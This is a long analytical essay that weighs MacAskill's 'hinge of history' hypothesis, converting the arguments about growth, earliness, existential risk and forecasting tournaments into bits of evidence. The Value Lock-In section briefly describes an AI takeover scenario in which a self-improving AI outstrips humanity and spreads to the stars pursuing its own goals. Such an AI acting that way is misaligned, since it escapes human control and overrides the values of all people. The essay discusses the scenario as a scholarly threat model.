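Few people dispute that humanity lives on a single planet, that its population is tiny compared with what it could become, and that its economy is growing faster than it can for very long. These three facts are MacAskill's best evidence for the hinge of history hypothesis, and nobody can dismiss them as products of salience. But all three may reflect the single fact that we live early.

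### One planet

If humanity settles other stars, nearly everyone who ever lives will belong to a civilisation spread over many planets. MacAskill gives three reasons why the few people who lived when humanity had only one planet might be unusually influential. A single disaster could kill them all, which was Parfit's argument at the Oxford Union. Their civilisation is small, so any one donor's money is a relatively large share of its total wealth. They can also reach almost everyone immediately, whereas a message to the nearest star takes four years and one across the galaxy takes a hundred thousand.

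MacAskill thinks the argument deserves a "major update", especially in the form that stresses how small civilisation is today. Parfit's version is much weaker. Without any effort to prevent it, the chance of a large asteroid hitting Earth is about one in a million per century. Astronomers have already found every near-Earth asteroid more than 10 km across and over 95% of those above 1 km. Many mammals survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and humans are more numerous, more widespread and better equipped than they were. Specialists in extinction risk tend to worry more about hostile agents, above all a superintelligent machine, and a second planet would offer little protection against one.

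The single-planet period may also last a long time. MacAskill expects people could remain mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, and then mostly within the solar system for much longer. Light crosses the asteroid belt in about an hour, so even then one group could influence everyone else fairly easily. This century is therefore probably one of hundreds in which people live on one planet.

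### Why growth has to slow

The growth argument comes from the economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*. MacAskill's version supposes that the world economy grows by only 2% a year, well below the 3.5% he gives as the current rate. After 10,000 years it would have grown by a factor of

1.02^10,000 ≈ 10⁸⁶

MacAskill puts this at 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. His figure implies that the galaxy has about 10⁶⁷ atoms. Even if it had 10⁷⁰, each atom would have to support 10¹⁶ times today's world output (own calculations).

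Hanson assumed faster growth, with the economy doubling every fifteen years and so growing by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ over the same period. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) calculates that at this rate, after 3,000 years each atom in the galaxy would have to support one person at today's standard of living. Growth would reach other limits sooner. According to Do the Math's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, energy use growing at 2.3% a year would match the output of the sun in 1,400 years and that of the whole Milky Way in 2,500. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that computing power could keep doubling every two years for about 250 years before reaching its theoretical limit.

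These limits apply to energy and computing, but people can get more value from the same amount of either. MacAskill notes that the American economy grew by about half in twenty years without using more energy. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2009) was baffled by Hanson's pessimism because he expected working virtual reality within a century. If virtual experiences can keep improving, the number of atoms may not limit how much value people can get.

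In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, a follow-up to "This Can't Go On", Holden Karnofsky works out how good those experiences would have to be. He supposes that the best second of your life was worth as much as a year of the whole world's output, and that for every atom in the galaxy, one person lives a full year of such seconds. An economy growing at 2% a year would reach that value in about 9,150 years. About 1,200 years later, each person's year would have to be 20 billion times better. Karnofsky admits that this doesn't prove such growth impossible, but he asks why anyone would expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to continue for another ten thousand years.

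This is convincing enough here because we don't need an exact limit. If fast growth could last ten times as long as MacAskill supposes, it would provide 3.3 fewer bits of evidence (own calculation).

### What fast growth is worth

Fast growth is relevant because certain inventions may decide humanity's future. When technology advances quickly, people work through the possible inventions faster and are more likely to find a decisive one. MacAskill says that if you think there is at least a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth, your probability that we live in the most influential 10,000 years should also be at least 10%.

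To turn this into bits, take the prior of one in a million centuries from his 2019 post, and suppose that 100 of those centuries have fast growth (own calculation):

- probability of fast growth if this century is the most influential: 10%
- probability of fast growth if it is not: 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000

The Bayes factor is 1,000, or 10 bits of evidence. This raises the probability that this century is the most influential from one in a million to one in a thousand. Reaching 10% would take another 6.8 bits. The table shows the same calculation for shorter eras and for MacAskill's smaller future of 10,000 centuries.

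| Length of the fast-growth era | This century's share | Bits gained from 1 in a million | Bits gained from 1 in 10,000 | Bits left to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 centuries | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| 25 centuries | 1 in 250 | 12.0 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 3 centuries | 1 in 30 | 15.1 | 8.4 | 1.7 |

The last column is the same for both priors because the argument assigns the era a probability directly, so the result depends on the 10%. If a million centuries are equally likely to be the most influential, an era of 100 centuries starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Raising that to 10% already assumes about 10 bits of evidence.

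The claim is better founded than most. Evidence this strong needs a very low false-alarm rate, and physical limits keep the rate low here. However prone people are to exaggerate the importance of their own time, 2% growth is possible in no more than about a hundred centuries. But people chose growth as the mark of an influential century only after looking at our own. People in the distant future could cite their vast population or superior knowledge instead, so we have to assign some of the probability to those marks too.

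The 10% figure may also not apply to a shorter era. An era of three centuries would be about right if growth is already fading, and the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks it may be. World growth has fallen from around 6% a year in the mid-1960s to about 3.5%, even though the economy has doubled three times since then. The Center's rough model assumes that growth slows after 1965 in the same way as it sped up before. In that model, the world economy doubles sixteen times between the years 920 and 2992, including about five times in the twentieth century and three in the twenty-first (own calculation). If influence follows the pace of progress, the twentieth century was more influential than the twenty-first.

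It is also uncertain whether influence follows the pace of progress. The Center suggests that small changes may matter most when growth is fastest, as marks on a balloon expand when it inflates. It adds that influence might instead depend on absolute growth, which is higher now than in the 1960s, or on how few people are alive. MacAskill points out that rapid change makes long-term plans unreliable. Someone trying to help the distant future may achieve more in a stable period, when long-term projects are easier to run and most people neglect them.

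Even so, he considers this the strongest argument for the hypothesis. In *Q&A with Will MacAskill*, a public session from 2020, he regretted that the debate over his forum post had focused on the prior, because he thought there was more to learn from what is distinctive about the present. He had moved "somewhat further" towards the growth argument and had become more open to growth rising to 5%, 10% or more over the coming century. Faster growth would reach the limits sooner, which would shorten the era and move us down the table.

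### Ten bits, not thirty

The other two facts, that we live on one planet and have a small population, should not be counted in the same way. If each were also worth 10 bits, the total would be 30, and the probability that this century is the most influential would rise from one in a million to 99.9% (own calculation), which nobody in this debate believes.

The chain rule shows the mistake. Suppose that out of a million centuries to come, the first 1,000 are on one planet with a small population, and the first 100 also have fast growth. Suppose also that the most influential century has a 50% chance of being among the first 1,000 and a 10% chance of being among the first 100 (own example). We can then consider the facts in either order.

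| Fact | Bits if we start with the planet | Bits if we start with growth |
|---|---|---|
| One planet | 9.0 | 0 |
| Small population | 0 | 0 |
| Fast growth | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Total | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Whichever fact you consider first provides nearly all the bits of evidence. Once you know that you live on one planet, you would expect a small population whether or not the hypothesis is true. Fast growth still adds some evidence, because only a tenth of single-planet centuries have it. Someone who thought that an influential single-planet century had a 50% chance of fast growth, instead of the 20% implied here, would get 2.3 bits from growth and 11.3 bits in total.

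The numbers are invented, but the overlap doesn't depend on them. A civilisation spreads out, fills the available space and runs into physical limits as it ages, so we would expect all three facts to be true of a young one.

### Shlegeris on the improbability of being early

Buck Shlegeris drew a more radical conclusion from this in a reply to MacAskill's forum post. He argues that if the future is vast, it is already surprising that we live so early, and living at the most influential time adds little to that surprise. If 10% of all the people who have ever lived are alive today, then belonging to the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people, which we apparently are.

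With a trillion trillion people to come, the probability of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 10 trillion, or −43.2 bits. The probability of being in this particular century is 1 in 100 trillion, or −46.5 bits (own calculations). Anyone who accepts that we are among the first 100 billion has already accepted 43.2 of those bits, which leaves 3.3 for being in this century.

This doesn't yet show that early people are influential. In the discussion that followed, a commenter restated the argument using Bayes' rule. Let E be the claim that you are among the earliest 100 billion people, H the claim that you are among the most influential 10 billion, and N the number of people who will ever live:

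P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E) = P(E | H) × (10¹⁰/N) ÷ (10¹¹/N) = P(E | H) ÷ 10

N cancels, so the size of the future no longer matters. The remaining term is P(E | H), the chance that a highly influential person lives early. If it is 10%, you have a 1% chance of being highly influential, and if it is 100%, a 10% chance (own calculation). Shlegeris thinks early influence is quite plausible even before we consider where we are in history. A small population can die out easily, people spread over many stars cannot all die in one disaster, and some technologies may end the danger for good if civilisation survives long enough to build them.

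MacAskill replied that he would rather treat our early place in history as evidence than build it into the prior. The commenter answered that both methods must give the same result, and MacAskill agreed.

Shlegeris also applies MacAskill's suspicion of exceptional claims to the claim that the future is vast. If we refuse to believe that we are exceptional, we should doubt that we are early. We might not be early for two main reasons. The future may be short, so that the 100 billion people born so far are a large part of the total. Or we may live in a simulation. If later civilisations run many detailed simulations of their own past, most people who seem to live early are simulated, and little that they do affects the real future.

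MacAskill accepts that these considerations make a simulation more likely, but he objects to putting nearly all the weight on one explanation when there are many ways to lack influence. In *The outside-view argument (in response to your first argument)*, he writes that his argument has no implications for the size of extinction risk this century. The risk could be high now and stay high for many centuries, or be low now and rise later. People might also be unable to reduce it, or lack the knowledge to act wisely. This is a good reply to the charge that his prior forces him to expect a short future, but it doesn't answer Shlegeris's point that living early in a vast future is itself enormously improbable, and that MacAskill accepts it on ordinary evidence.

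Shlegeris adds that the same suspicion should make MacAskill doubt his own advice to save. If money can compound for centuries, the earliest investors have far more power than nearly everyone who comes later. MacAskill doesn't contradict himself, because his definition of influentialness excludes investment. But anyone who finds it hard to believe that we could be so important should find it nearly as hard to believe that our savings could give us that much power.

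Taking these facts into account, MacAskill put the probability of the hypothesis between 0.1% and 1% when Greg Lewis pressed him in a comment thread. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* points to that thread. The range, which he described as "very made-up and very unstable", came from his forum post. Reaching it takes an update of 10 to 13 bits from a prior of one in a million, or 17 to 20 bits from the paper's prior of one in a hundred million (own calculations).

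MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about dangerous technology can be worth much more than a single clinical trial, yet he allows informal arguments about earliness and growth to be worth at least six (own calculation). Lewis asked why, if those arguments can take us more than halfway, further arguments couldn't take us the rest of the way. One answer is that the facts about growth and planets have a low false-alarm rate for a reason anyone can check, while arguments about a particular technology may not. But that is a reason to examine those arguments one by one, and 3.5 to 6.8 more bits of evidence would now be enough to reach a probability of 10%.

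### Will later people know better?

MacAskill's main evidence against the view that we live at the most influential time is his claim that people's influence has grown with their knowledge. If that trend continues, people in later centuries will use our money better than we can.

MacAskill asks whether we would want a well-educated European in 1600 to spend money on doing good or to pass it on to us. That person believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of piles of straw. They knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival and could have done nothing about them. They probably also approved of torture and slavery. The case for passing the money on is less clear for 1920 or 1970, but MacAskill thinks it still holds. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and the ethics of future populations became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984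 book. As a check, he considers donors who want to help only their own contemporaries and finds the same trend, since nobody in the 1920s could buy cheap life-saving medicine for the very poor.

Laplace's rule gives a rough estimate of how strong this evidence is (own calculation). It puts the probability that the next century will *not* bring another rise at 1/2 with no record, and at 1/6 after four rises, one for each century since 1600. This century cannot be the most influential if the next one surpasses it, so, other things equal, the trend cuts the probability of the hypothesis to a third of what it was. That is 1.6 bits of evidence against it, the same as one of MacAskill's trials.

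Even that may be too much. Mogensen observes that MacAskill mostly compares the past with the present, and says little to show that people in earlier periods were more influential than those before them. The comparisons with 1600, 1920 and 1970 all end at the present, so if we overrate our own influence, all three are wrong. If they show only a single rise, from the past to the present, Laplace's rule gives 0.6 bits (own calculation).

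Mogensen also notes that the comparison implies our century is the most influential so far, a claim with a low prior probability under MacAskill's own rule. Over the 2,000 centuries of our species, that probability is 1 in 2,000, and it takes 11 bits of evidence to make the claim more likely than not (own calculation). MacAskill apparently thinks that a few facts about witchcraft, medicine and moral progress can provide that much evidence.

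Another objection is that people in the past caused the present, so it would be surprising if they had less influence than we do. Mogensen thinks the claim that they had less makes sense only because MacAskill counts much of what they did for later generations as investment. A similar difficulty is that MacAskill measures expected good by *our* beliefs, which imply that somebody in 1600 had opportunities they knew nothing about. Mogensen suggests asking instead how much good they would have done if they had tried, acting on their own beliefs, and valuing the result by ours.

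His last objection is the most damaging for a donor, who has to choose between spending and investing. MacAskill shows at most that direct spending does more good than it used to. Suppose that investing has always done as much good as spending. The trend MacAskill describes would still hold, but it would give no reason to save.

The trend also has to end. MacAskill says that the growth of knowledge must slow and may already have begun to, and that each generation has less future left to affect. Shlegeris argues that if influence has risen because extinction risk has risen, it can't keep rising for long in any civilisation that survives. Past experience therefore favours later centuries over this one, but it doesn't show how much later. If knowledge stops growing at about the same time as the economy, the most influential people could live near the end of the fast-growth era, and a 10% probability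 for the era as a whole would still be reasonable.

### This era and this year

In the paper, MacAskill concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but he sees no strong reason to think they are alive now. In the 2020 session, he said he wished he had stressed the difference between these claims more, because a donor deciding whether to give needs to know about this year, and few of the arguments for an important century apply to one year more than another. He added that influence also varies over a single lifetime, and that small donors should expect to spend most of their lives waiting for a good moment.

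The table shows how many more bits of evidence are needed to reach a 10% probability that we live at the most influential time, if the fast-growth era has a 10% chance of containing that time and every part of the era is equally likely to be it (own calculations).

| Most influential period | Era of 100 centuries | Era of 3 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| This century | 6.8 | 1.7 |
| This decade | 10.1 | 5.1 |
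| This year | 13.4 | 8.4 |

Growth, population and the number of planets barely change from one year to the next, so they cannot provide the bits of evidence in the bottom row. Evidence that this year or this decade is the most influential would have to concern something about to happen.

However, a donor may not need to know exactly when influence peaks. Suppose a fund earns 5% a year and we ignore diminishing returns. Waiting another year is better as long as influence falls by less than about 5% in that year (own calculation). The best time to give therefore comes after the peak, when influence starts to fall faster than the money grows, so a donor who knew that this was the most influential year in history could still do better by waiting until the next.

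## Arguments from dangerous technology and lasting control

Growth and population change too slowly to distinguish this century from those around it. Arguments about particular technologies might distinguish it, because a new weapon or machine arrives at a definite time. MacAskill describes two worldviews built on such arguments, the Time of Perils and Value Lock-In. The arguments provide fewer bits of evidence if they could all rest on the same mistake.

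### Two ways for the present to be decisive

The name "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) a history that might repeat itself on many planets. Intelligent life evolves, discovers the laws of nature, and finds that this knowledge can save or take lives on a vast scale. Some civilisations set limits on what people may do and survive, while others perish. On this view, humanity entered its dangerous period when it built nuclear weapons, and it will soon be able to engineer diseases that could kill everyone. The danger should pass within a few centuries, because by then people will either be wise enough to control these technologies or have settled other planets. Ord defends the view at length in *The Precipice* (2020). He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) this century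 at about one in six.

MacAskill stresses that the argument from dangerous technology works only if the danger is temporary. If extinction risk will be higher in some later century, that century may be more important than ours. If the risk stays high forever, humanity has a short future whatever we do. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity would last about six more centuries on average (own calculation), so preventing extinction now would gain little.

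Value Lock-In is the view that some technology will soon let the people or machines then in power keep their values in force indefinitely. MacAskill associates it with Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and with Yudkowsky. In their scenario, someone builds an AI that can improve its own intelligence, and each improvement makes the next one easier. Within days or weeks, it may be more intelligent than all of humanity combined. It could then spread to the stars and use their resources to pursue its goals. If people controlled it, their values would determine the future instead.

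In *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), MacAskill divides this view into two claims, that a single short period determines most of how the future goes and that this period is now. He finds the combination extraordinary, though he doesn't suggest that Bostrom or Yudkowsky thinks the scenario very likely. Bostrom writes only that human-level AI has a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by the middle of the century.

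Accepting the scenario means accepting that ours is the most influential time, not just one of many important ones. MacAskill concludes that anyone who finds the hinge of history hypothesis too improbable must reject the scenario too. Conversely, if you give the scenario a 5% chance of happening this century, you must give at least a 5% chance to this century being the most influential. The dispute is then about whether we can judge the scenario more reliably than a prior based on counting centuries.

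### What the two views have in common

| Premise | Time of Perils | Value Lock-In | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future could be vast | Yes, if humanity survives | Yes, whoever controls it | Yes |
| A new technology can settle the future for good | Weapons or engineered diseases kill everyone | A machine, or whoever controls it, fixes its values | In part |
| The decisive period is close | It began with nuclear weapons and will last a few centuries | It will come within decades or centuries | Yes |
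| Later people will have less influence | The risk falls as people grow wiser or spread out | Those in control stay in control | No |
| People alive now can change the outcome | By reducing the risk | By affecting whose values prevail | Yes |

The two views partly share the second premise, because almost two thirds of Ord's one-in-six risk comes from superintelligent AI with the wrong goals, which is also central to Value Lock-In. If AI were harmless, his total would fall to roughly 1 in 15 (own calculation). Both views also assume we should judge events by their effect on the whole future. When MacAskill gave talks on this subject, the most common objection was probably that future people don't matter.

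The two worldviews are different ways for the hypothesis to be true, so we cannot count them as two separate items of evidence. If both are equally probable, accepting the second at most doubles the probability of the hypothesis, which adds about one bit of evidence. Any further bits have to come from the arguments for each view.

### Five arguments and one mistake

A sceptic can find each of these arguments persuasive and still deny that together they make a stronger case, because the people who make them form a small group and read one another's work. MacAskill believes that Sagan influenced Parfit, for example. He is the leading critic of the hypothesis, but he belongs to the group that produced it. He co-founded effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, and many of those who worry about extinction belong to it. He also thanks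 Ord and Karnofsky for influencing his paper.

The two biases MacAskill suspects, salience and confirmation bias, would also affect all the arguments at once, because neither is specific to one technology.

Suppose there are five arguments, about nuclear war, engineered disease, AI with the wrong goals, a small group that uses AI to rule permanently, and a totalitarian state that never falls. Suppose also that each has a Bayes factor of 10, which is 3.3 bits (invented ratings). If they are independent, they add up as follows (own calculation):

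- prior of one in a million: −19.9 bits
- five arguments: 16.6 bits
- total: −3.3 bits, or a probability of about 9%

Now suppose that if the hypothesis is false, there is a 5% chance that a shared error would have produced all five arguments. Their joint Bayes factor then falls from 100,000 to 20, by the shared-error formula used for the witnesses. Together they provide 4.3 bits of evidence, only one bit more than the first argument alone, and the probability of the hypothesis is about 1 in 50,000.

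The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities of a shared error. It also includes the 0.1% to 1% range that MacAskill reached in his forum post after considering growth and our early place in history (own calculations).

| Chance of a shared error | Bits from five arguments | From 1 in a million | From 0.1% | From 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 9% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.1% | 50% | 91% |
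| 1% | 6.6 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 4.3 | 1 in 50,000 | 2% | 17% |
| 20% | 2.3 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.5% | 5% |

Someone who uses the last two columns could count growth twice. Anyone who has already taken growth into account should expect some dangerous inventions, so an argument about AI or engineered disease adds only what it shows about those technologies in particular. A rating of 10 to 1 may be fair for someone who knows nothing about growth but too high for someone who has already moved to 1%.

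### Selecting the arguments that persuade

Even without a shared error, five persuasive arguments may be weak evidence if they are the best of a longer list. Suppose an argument of this kind always seems persuasive when its conclusion is true, and one time in ten when it is false. Suppose too that people pass on only the arguments that persuade them. A reader who has seen five persuasive arguments then knows that at least five of those tried were persuasive, but not how many others failed. The table shows how likely it is that at least five would seem persuasive if the hypothesis is false (own calculations).

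| Arguments tried | Chance that at least five seem persuasive | Most bits possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 |
| 10 | 1 in 600 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 4% | 4.5 |
| 50 | 57% | 0.8 |

If people tried twenty arguments, selection alone weakens the case about as much as a 5% chance that the arguments share an error. If they tried fifty, we would expect about five to seem persuasive by luck. Anyone who knew about the failures would do better to count them directly. Under these assumptions, a single failed argument would refute the hypothesis, because every argument would seem persuasive if the hypothesis were true. Real arguments don't fit these assumptions so neatly, but we would still learn more from a list of failed arguments than from a sixth successful one.

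Selection also affects who makes the arguments. People who find the case for extinction risk convincing are more likely to spend their careers on it. A survey of specialists may therefore find agreement that existed before any of them studied the subject. This does not show that the specialists are wrong, since the same selection happens in fields whose central claims are true.

### Earlier claims to a decisive moment

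The 5% chance of a shared error was a guess. One way to estimate it is to count how often people have wrongly claimed to live at the decisive moment. MacAskill's only example of such a mistake is Li Si, the adviser to the ruler of Qin.

Li Si's argument has the same form as Value Lock-In. He warned that if the ruler waited, the other states would form an alliance and nobody could ever conquer them. But the Qin dynasty fell in 206 BC, fifteen years after it unified China, although the idea of a united China survived.

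One case is not enough to estimate the rate of false alarms. Suppose historians searched fifty centuries for them, counting at most one per century (own example). If they found none, Laplace's rule would put the rate at 1 in 52, which would limit the evidence from an alarm to 5.7 bits. Finding one would lower the limit to 4.7 bits, and finding ten would lower it to 2.2. The 5% in the ledger is between the estimates for one and two false alarms.

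The result depends on which claims count as false alarms. The limit concerns evidence as persuasive as ours, and few earlier claims had anything comparable. There are many false alarms if the test is how convinced people were, because preachers have announced the end of the world many times and their followers were often certain of it. Li Si could point to a strong army and a capable ruler, but so could advisers in many states, and he had no account of why conquest should last forever. Nobody before 1945 could point to a nuclear weapon, and MacAskill writes that an educated European in 1600 could not have known how long the future might be.

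If we count only claims backed by comparable evidence, there are almost none. Sagan and Parfit made such claims, but about the same period as ours, so they are not separate trials, and nobody knows yet whether they were wrong. With no completed cases, Laplace's rule gives a false-alarm rate of 1/2, which reflects ignorance of the rate rather than an estimate of it. A sceptic will prefer the broader count because human biases were the same in every century, while a defender will prefer the narrower one because the quality of the evidence varied. Neither count supports a rate as low as 1 in 1,000.

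Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy in this field is slow and that long-run outcomes have "elusive proxies". Researchers can still test whether well-informed outsiders find the arguments persuasive.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on those threats, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director discusses the design. His team spent about six months defining the questions and paid cash prizes to participants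 whose explanations their teammates found most useful. The team defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of the world's people within five years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall results, and the AI figures come from the interview and readers' comments on the announcement. The last column shows how much evidence it would take to move the superforecasters to the experts' figure (own calculations).

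| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% | 2.7 |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% | 1.3 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 3.0 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% | 2.7 |

Every gap is smaller than 3.3 bits, so one new argument with a Bayes factor of 10 would have closed any of them. Yet Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. This shows that people who have heard the experts' arguments don't agree that they have a Bayes factor of 10. The arguments may still have some value, since the superforecasters may have known them already and included them in their first estimates. The experts were also just as unmoved by the opposing arguments.

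Karger and colleagues find the stalemate less puzzling if the participants were looking for confirmation of what they already believed than if they were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. The questions would not be settled for decades, so wrong answers would not embarrass them until then. In support, the researchers report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is the best evidence so far for the confirmation bias that MacAskill suspected.

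The tournament also provides evidence of dependence, because people who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for engineered disease and nuclear war. Karger suggests that participants may differ in how fragile they think the world is, or in how well they expect governments to respond. If so, the five ratings in the ledger partly repeat one judgement. That judgement could still be correct. If governments really are bad at managing new dangers, all the risks are higher, and a careful forecaster should raise all the estimates.

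Some of the dependence was more direct. Karger recalls experts who said they were basing their forecasts on Ord's book, so those forecasts add little independent evidence to his. According to readers' comments on the announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

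In one experiment, the institute asked members of the public about extinction. When people answered in odds instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. The wording alone shifted the estimates by 20 bits, more than all five arguments in the ledger. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions, but nobody had tested this. If the effect persists among them even in part, it is a shared error that would inflate every estimate in the table.

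### More time, and some answers

Several participants blamed the format for the lack of persuasion. One wrote that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the subject. The institute therefore ran a second project with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. According to Karger, the worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. The two groups spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and came to understand each other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly converged. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but the best one they found would be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

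The same people nearly agreed about the next thousand years, with the worried group giving a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics giving 30%. The two groups were 8.4 bits apart about this century and 0.6 bits apart about the millennium (own calculations). The gap narrowed partly because the longer forecast also covered disasters that killed half of humanity. Even so, the sceptics largely accept the danger but doubt that it will come soon, so in MacAskill's terms they dispute the claim that the decisive period is now.

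By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than actually occurred, and both underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results: scores on three standard tests of language models, and gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The last column converts the ratio into bits (own calculations).

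| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Bits in favour of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% | 1.8 |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 1.1 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 1.9 |

These add up to 6 bits, which would be strong evidence that the experts understand AI better if the four results were independent. But all four may reflect the same surprise, that AI improved faster than either group expected. Anyone who had seen the first three should have raised their estimate of the fourth, so the true total is probably much closer to 2 bits than to 6.

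Accuracy on these questions also doesn't help us decide whom to believe about extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which means that the participants' short-run errors were at least partly independent. We can't check whether the same is true of their errors about 2100.

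### Do the arguments stand or fall together?

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that nuclear, biological and AI risks have different causes, so a mistake about how fast AI will improve would not make the nuclear risk lower. If the 5% shared error could have produced only three of the five arguments, and the other two are independent of it and of each other, the total evidence is 10.9 bits instead of 4.3. That is enough to raise a probability of 0.1% to 66% (own calculation).

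The forecasts give this reply some support. In a comparison from the comments on the institute's announcement, Ord and the superforecasters almost agree on the risk from nuclear war (0.1% and 0.074%). But Ord puts the risk from engineered disease at about 3%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.01%, a gap of 8.3 bits (own calculation). The comparison is rough, because Ord includes catastrophes short of extinction and his estimates cover a different period, ending in 2120. Still, a general tendency to worry probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, since it should produce similar gaps for both dangers.

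The dangers are independent because they have different causes, but the hypothesis also requires that the future be vast, that the decisive period be close, and that people alive now be able to change the outcome. The two worldviews share these premises, and evidence about warheads or viruses does little to support them. A mistake about any one of them could undermine all five arguments.

Defenders can also point out that people outside effective altruism have reached similar conclusions. MacAskill notes that Turing and Good saw possible dangers from AI long before the movement existed. Few of the superforecasters had any connection with it, yet they gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe by 2100. They may have been an unusually worried sample, since Karger says that three superforecasters refused to take part because they didn't think the risks were real. Their estimates support the claim that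 this is a dangerous time but are little evidence about whether a later time will matter more. The sceptics' 30% estimate for the next thousand years fits Parfit's claim about the next few centuries better than MacAskill's claim about people alive today.

The remaining reply is that critics must show a correlation rather than presume one. Otherwise, anybody could dismiss any list of arguments by mentioning an unknown bias. This is fair up to a point, since MacAskill names two biases but does not measure how much either contributes to any particular argument, and the tournament's correlations could have an explanation other than bias.

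But independence needs evidence as well. Counting the full 16.6 bits assumes that a shared error is impossible, and counting even 15.6 requires the probability of one to be no more than about 1 in 100,000. Nobody could justify such confidence about a small group of people who read each other's work. The requirement is much less strict for those who start from a higher probability. The five arguments can raise a starting probability of 1% to 10% as long as the chance of a shared error is below about 9%. For a starting probability of 0.1%, that chance has to be below 0.9% (own calculations), and neither the historical record nor the tournament can show that it is.

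## MacAskill's change of view and the evidence from AI progress

In March 2025, MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity he co-founded, that he had changed his mind about AI and had come to distrust the kind of reasoning behind his earlier scepticism. He now took seriously the idea that AI could match humans within three to five years, and took even more seriously the idea that very rapid technological change would follow.

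MacAskill contrasted the outside view with the inside view. The outside view treats our time as one among many and expects long-run trends to continue. He had argued from this view that the hypothesis was improbable. The inside view starts from the causes of a particular change. In early 2020, for example, anyone who took the exponential growth of the coronavirus seriously could see that the world was about to change, though no one could have predicted this from the broad trends of recent decades.

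Since making his sceptical argument, MacAskill had informally compared how well the two approaches predicted events. (He dated the argument to 2017, but the forum post appeared in 2019.) He found that the inside view, as some people in his community practised it, had done better on the pandemic, the date of the vaccine, solar power and the growth of AI. Some of these people had also bet money on their predictions and earned far more than the market.

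His other reason was that the direct evidence about AI had improved. Models did fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, the skill they would need to improve themselves. Computing power and algorithmic efficiency were growing fast along well-documented trends. Investors were turning AI from a tiny share of the economy into a large one, a change that can happen only once.

MacAskill said he wished he had made his comparison more formal, and he acknowledged that superforecasters do not share many of his current views. He gave no new probability for the hinge of history hypothesis when he explained his change of view, so we have to work out how much each reason could affect the probability.

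A good track record is evidence about the people who make the arguments. It lowers their estimated false-alarm rate, which raises the limit on how much their arguments can prove. Measurements of AI progress are evidence about the claim itself, or at least about one of its premises.

### What four good predictions are worth

Suppose the inside view's predictions are right 90% of the time if it is reliable and 30% of the time if it is not (invented figures). Each correct prediction then multiplies the odds that it is reliable by 3, so four independent correct predictions multiply them by 81, which is 6.3 bits of evidence.

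These bits support the claim that the method is reliable, so we cannot add them to the bits for the hypothesis. To see what they do for the hypothesis, suppose we began with a 1 in 10 chance that the method was reliable. Suppose also that a reliable method produces a persuasive argument for a false conclusion of this kind 1% of the time, and an unreliable one 30% of the time. The false-alarm rate starts at

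0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 30% = 27%

which limits the evidence to 1.9 bits. After four successes, the method is 90% likely to be reliable, the false-alarm rate falls to 3.9%, and the limit rises to 4.7 bits. The track record of 6.3 bits has bought 2.8 bits of extra room for the arguments (own calculations).

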